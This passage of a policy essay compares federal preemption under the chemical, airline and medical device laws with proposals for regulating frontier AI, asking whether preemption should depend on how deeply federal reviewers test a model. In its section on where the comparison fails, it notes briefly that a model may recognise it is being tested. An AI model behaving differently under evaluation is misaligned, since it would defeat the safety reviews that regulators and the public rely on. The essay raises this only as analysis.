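Suppose the EPA began evaluating a dry-cleaning solvent for cancer risk in January 2027 and published the evaluation's scope that June. Oregon could not then impose a new ban on dry cleaners' use of the solvent because of cancer risk until the evaluation came out, or until July 2030 at the latest. It could still restrict the solvent in paint if the scope did not cover paint. If the EPA found an unreasonable risk in 2029, Oregon could pass its ban and enforce it until the federal rule took effect.

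The reform also gave the states several protections:

- State restrictions on a specific chemical that date from before April 22, 2016, survive, as do actions under state laws that were in effect on August 31, 2003.
- States can require companies to report or monitor things that federal law doesn't already require.
- A state can copy a federal requirement and enforce it, with penalties no harsher than the federal ones.
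- The EPA must exempt a state from the pause if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor break federal law. A state that acted early enough also qualifies. If the EPA doesn't answer within 110 days, the state gets its exemption automatically.
- The EPA may waive the effect of a final decision for "compelling conditions", but here it has 180 days, and silence doesn't help the state.
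- Injury suits survive in full, including claims of negligence and failure to warn.

A missed federal deadline would benefit the developer under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, whereas states benefit when the EPA is late in evaluating a chemical, because they can regulate it.

The EPA has often run late on its chemical reviews. Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026) reported in May that a missed deadline had opened more than a dozen chemicals to state rules. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counted 38 chemicals at some stage of evaluation or regulation and found that the agency was behind its statutory schedule. A 2023 Government Accountability Office report, listed in a U.S. House hearing record, attributed missed deadlines partly to gaps in workforce planning. CAISI, which has trouble keeping a director, could easily have the same problem.

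Few states have used the opening. They may lack the scientists to write restrictions, or may not want to spend years on one that the EPA could preempt soon afterward. If the second reason is right, a pause discourages states from acting even after it expires.

The EPA has also been reconsidering chemical rules it had already finished. In May 2025, it told a court that it would reconsider part of its rule on the solvent trichloroethylene, a process it expected to take 18 to 24 months, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*. By March 2026, courts had paused three of seven lawsuits over Biden-era chemical rules so that the agency could rewrite the rules (Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Paused Chemical Lawsuits Offer Path to Regulatory Overhaul* (2026)). Under the statute, preemption depends on whether a final rule exists and what it covers, not on how strict it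 is, so a weaker federal rule could continue to preempt stricter state restrictions.

Manufacturers have had less uniformity than they expected. Freedhoff says the changes have not worked as Congress intended, because chemicals don't move predictably through the process. States kept many of their older laws, and people who are harmed kept their right to sue. The people most likely to lose out are residents of a state that would have restricted a chemical during a pause, because they remain exposed to it while the EPA reviews it.

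Both sides are still arguing over the terms. Inside EPA's *Attorneys Seek Preemption As States Remain Active On Chemicals* (2025) reported that industry lawyers wanted Congress to clarify the preemption language. EWG's *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026), which opposes the change, says a House proposal would make it easier to override state laws. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* notes that the Senate's draft is more modest overall. So a preemption bargain can come up for renegotiation within ten years even without a sunset clause.

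### Airlines

The Airline Deregulation Act differs from the medical device and chemical laws because it cut both state and federal control of fares, routes and services. Bullock defends this as a legitimate choice. By 1978 governments had regulated air travel for decades, so Congress knew what it was removing. It had also decided that competition would serve passengers better than any regulator, state or federal.

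The Airline Deregulation Act let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes, and Congress expected passengers to benefit from the competition. States lost their power over fares, and passengers lost more state protection than the short list of subjects in the act's preemption clause suggests. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that states also could not use general consumer protection laws against deceptive fare advertising, because the clause covered any law "relating to" rates.

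The act is a poor precedent for the 2025 moratorium. As Bullock points out, most of the moratorium's supporters said Congress would write federal rules for AI later, not that AI should go unregulated. A law stopping states from regulating airplanes in general would have been unthinkable in 1978, even though aviation was far more familiar then than AI is now.

An airline-style clause could still suit some AI questions. If Congress studied algorithmic pricing and concluded that no government should restrict it, preempting state pricing rules would be consistent with that conclusion, even if the conclusion was wrong. That approach would be hard to defend for AI-assisted biological weapons, where even OpenAI now wants mandatory federal testing.

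### Should preemption follow the depth of review?

The device and chemical laws suggest that federal law should displace a state's safety rules only for risks that federal officials have examined and decided on. This goes further than Bullock's proposal to match the subjects of federal and state law. A federal disclosure law can sensibly replace a state disclosure law on the same subject without anyone testing a model. But if a state wants to ban a model as too dangerous, a federal disclosure law doesn't address the state's concern, because no federal official has decided whether the model is safe.

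The principle gives companies a reason to accept the harder review, because that review is how they gain protection from state law. It also keeps states from losing their authority to regulate because a federal agency is slow.

Ginsburg's comparison with drugs is a serious objection. The FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as devices, but drug law had no comparable preemption clause, and patients kept suing drugmakers for decades. A former chief counsel of the FDA described approval and lawsuits as separate layers of protection, because even a thorough review can miss a problem that appears only after years of use. The majority replied that Congress had written a preemption clause for devices and not for drugs. That answers the legal question, but it doesn't show that a thorough review makes lawsuits unnecessary.

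Supporters of uniform rules could object that contradictory state rules can harm a company that sells one product nationwide, whether or not a federal agency has examined the product. This is a fair point, but it doesn't apply to the current state frontier laws.

An agency can also spend thousands of hours reviewing a product and still reach the conclusion its political superiors want, and preemption would then protect a bad decision. Reviews can favor large companies too. In a separate opinion in *Durnell*, Justice Thomas called the EPA's registration process a formidable barrier for companies that can't afford the scientific studies it requires.

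### Which AI tests resemble a full review

*Riegel* depended on the FDA having judged the device safe enough and required the company to keep making it that way. The Court cited the hours of review mainly to show how much premarket approval differed from clearance. An hours threshold for AI preemption would be easy to set, and four evaluators working full time would reach 1,200 hours in seven and a half weeks, but meeting it would not require a similar safety judgment. Under *Riegel*'s reasoning, CAISI's current work is lighter than a device clearance, however skilled its staff are, because CAISI does not approve anything.

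| Arrangement | What the reviewer decides | Closest device route | State law displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's voluntary tests | Nothing binding | Lighter than clearance | None |
| OpenAI's 2025 offer | Nothing binding | Lighter than clearance | State rules on frontier model security |
| Great American AI Act | Whether safeguards are adequate, with no power to stop a release | Between clearance and approval | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years |
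| MONITOR Act | Whether a model may be released | Full approval | No stricter frontier laws |
| SAFE AI Act | Whether a model meets government standards before internal use or release | Full approval | No stricter frontier laws |

The AI proposals almost reverse the device model, in which deeper federal review justifies preemption. OpenAI asked for preemption in return for the lightest review, while the bills with the deepest review would leave stricter state laws in place. If Congress applied the device model consistently, the case for preempting state safety rules would be strongest under MONITOR and SAFE and almost nonexistent under OpenAI's first offer.

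Even a full review would justify displacing only part of state law. The June 2026 order's test covers hacking, so under the chemical law's approach it could displace state rules about hacking risks but not those about biological weapons. The chemical law also lets states demand information that federal law doesn't. By analogy, much of SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law, could survive a federal decision that a model was safe.

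Congress would also need to specify whether people could still bring injury suits. In *Riegel*, the Court treated the duties behind an ordinary negligence suit as state "requirements". An AI statute that used the same word without a clear exemption might bar the families of people killed in an AI-assisted attack from suing the developer. The 2016 chemical law avoids this by naming the kinds of suit it preserves, and the Great American AI Act would have preserved common-law claims.

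### Where the comparison fails

**There is no agreed standard for a safe model.** The FDA's standard for medical devices, "reasonable assurance" of safety, is also vague, but the agency applies it to the uses on a device's label. It can accept a large risk for a small group of patients. It once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half survived with it, because the alternatives were worse. A frontier model has no such label. People use the same model to write poems and to look for software flaws, so a reviewer would have to weigh a very wide range of uses. Unlike a medical device, a model may also recognize that it is being tested.

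**Models change too fast.** A device maker needs permission for changes that affect safety, and that restriction was a large part of why full approval preempted state law. Applying the same restriction to AI could be dangerous, because a developer that discovers a way around its biological-weapon filters should fix them immediately, without waiting for a supplemental approval. But if the developer can change the model freely, the government's finding may soon apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

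Courts have faced a version of this problem with drug labels. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples with Roundup®*, state claims can reach companies that can update their own warnings, while companies that need the agency's permission first have a better preemption defense. An AI developer that insisted on the freedom to update its models would therefore have a weaker argument for immunity. Congress could compromise by allowing emergency fixes immediately and requiring a new review for major increases in capability, though "major" would need to be defined.

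**Only a handful of companies train frontier models**, so a well-funded CAISI could plausibly examine every important release in depth. The FDA handles thousands of devices a year, which is why most get the light review. But with so few developers, each decision would matter far more to the company concerned, and an administration could more easily reward or punish a particular company. Bullock thinks an FDA-style license for frontier AI is probably a bad idea, and that people who favor preemption would presumably oppose such heavy regulation however much state law it displaced.

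The harms also differ in scale. A defective catheter injures one patient at a time, and a lawsuit can pay for the operation. A model that helped someone start a pandemic could cause more deaths than its developer could ever pay damages for. If federal review failed, injury suits would therefore make up for less of the harm from a frontier model than from a catheter, so states would have more reason to want their own rules in force before anything went wrong.
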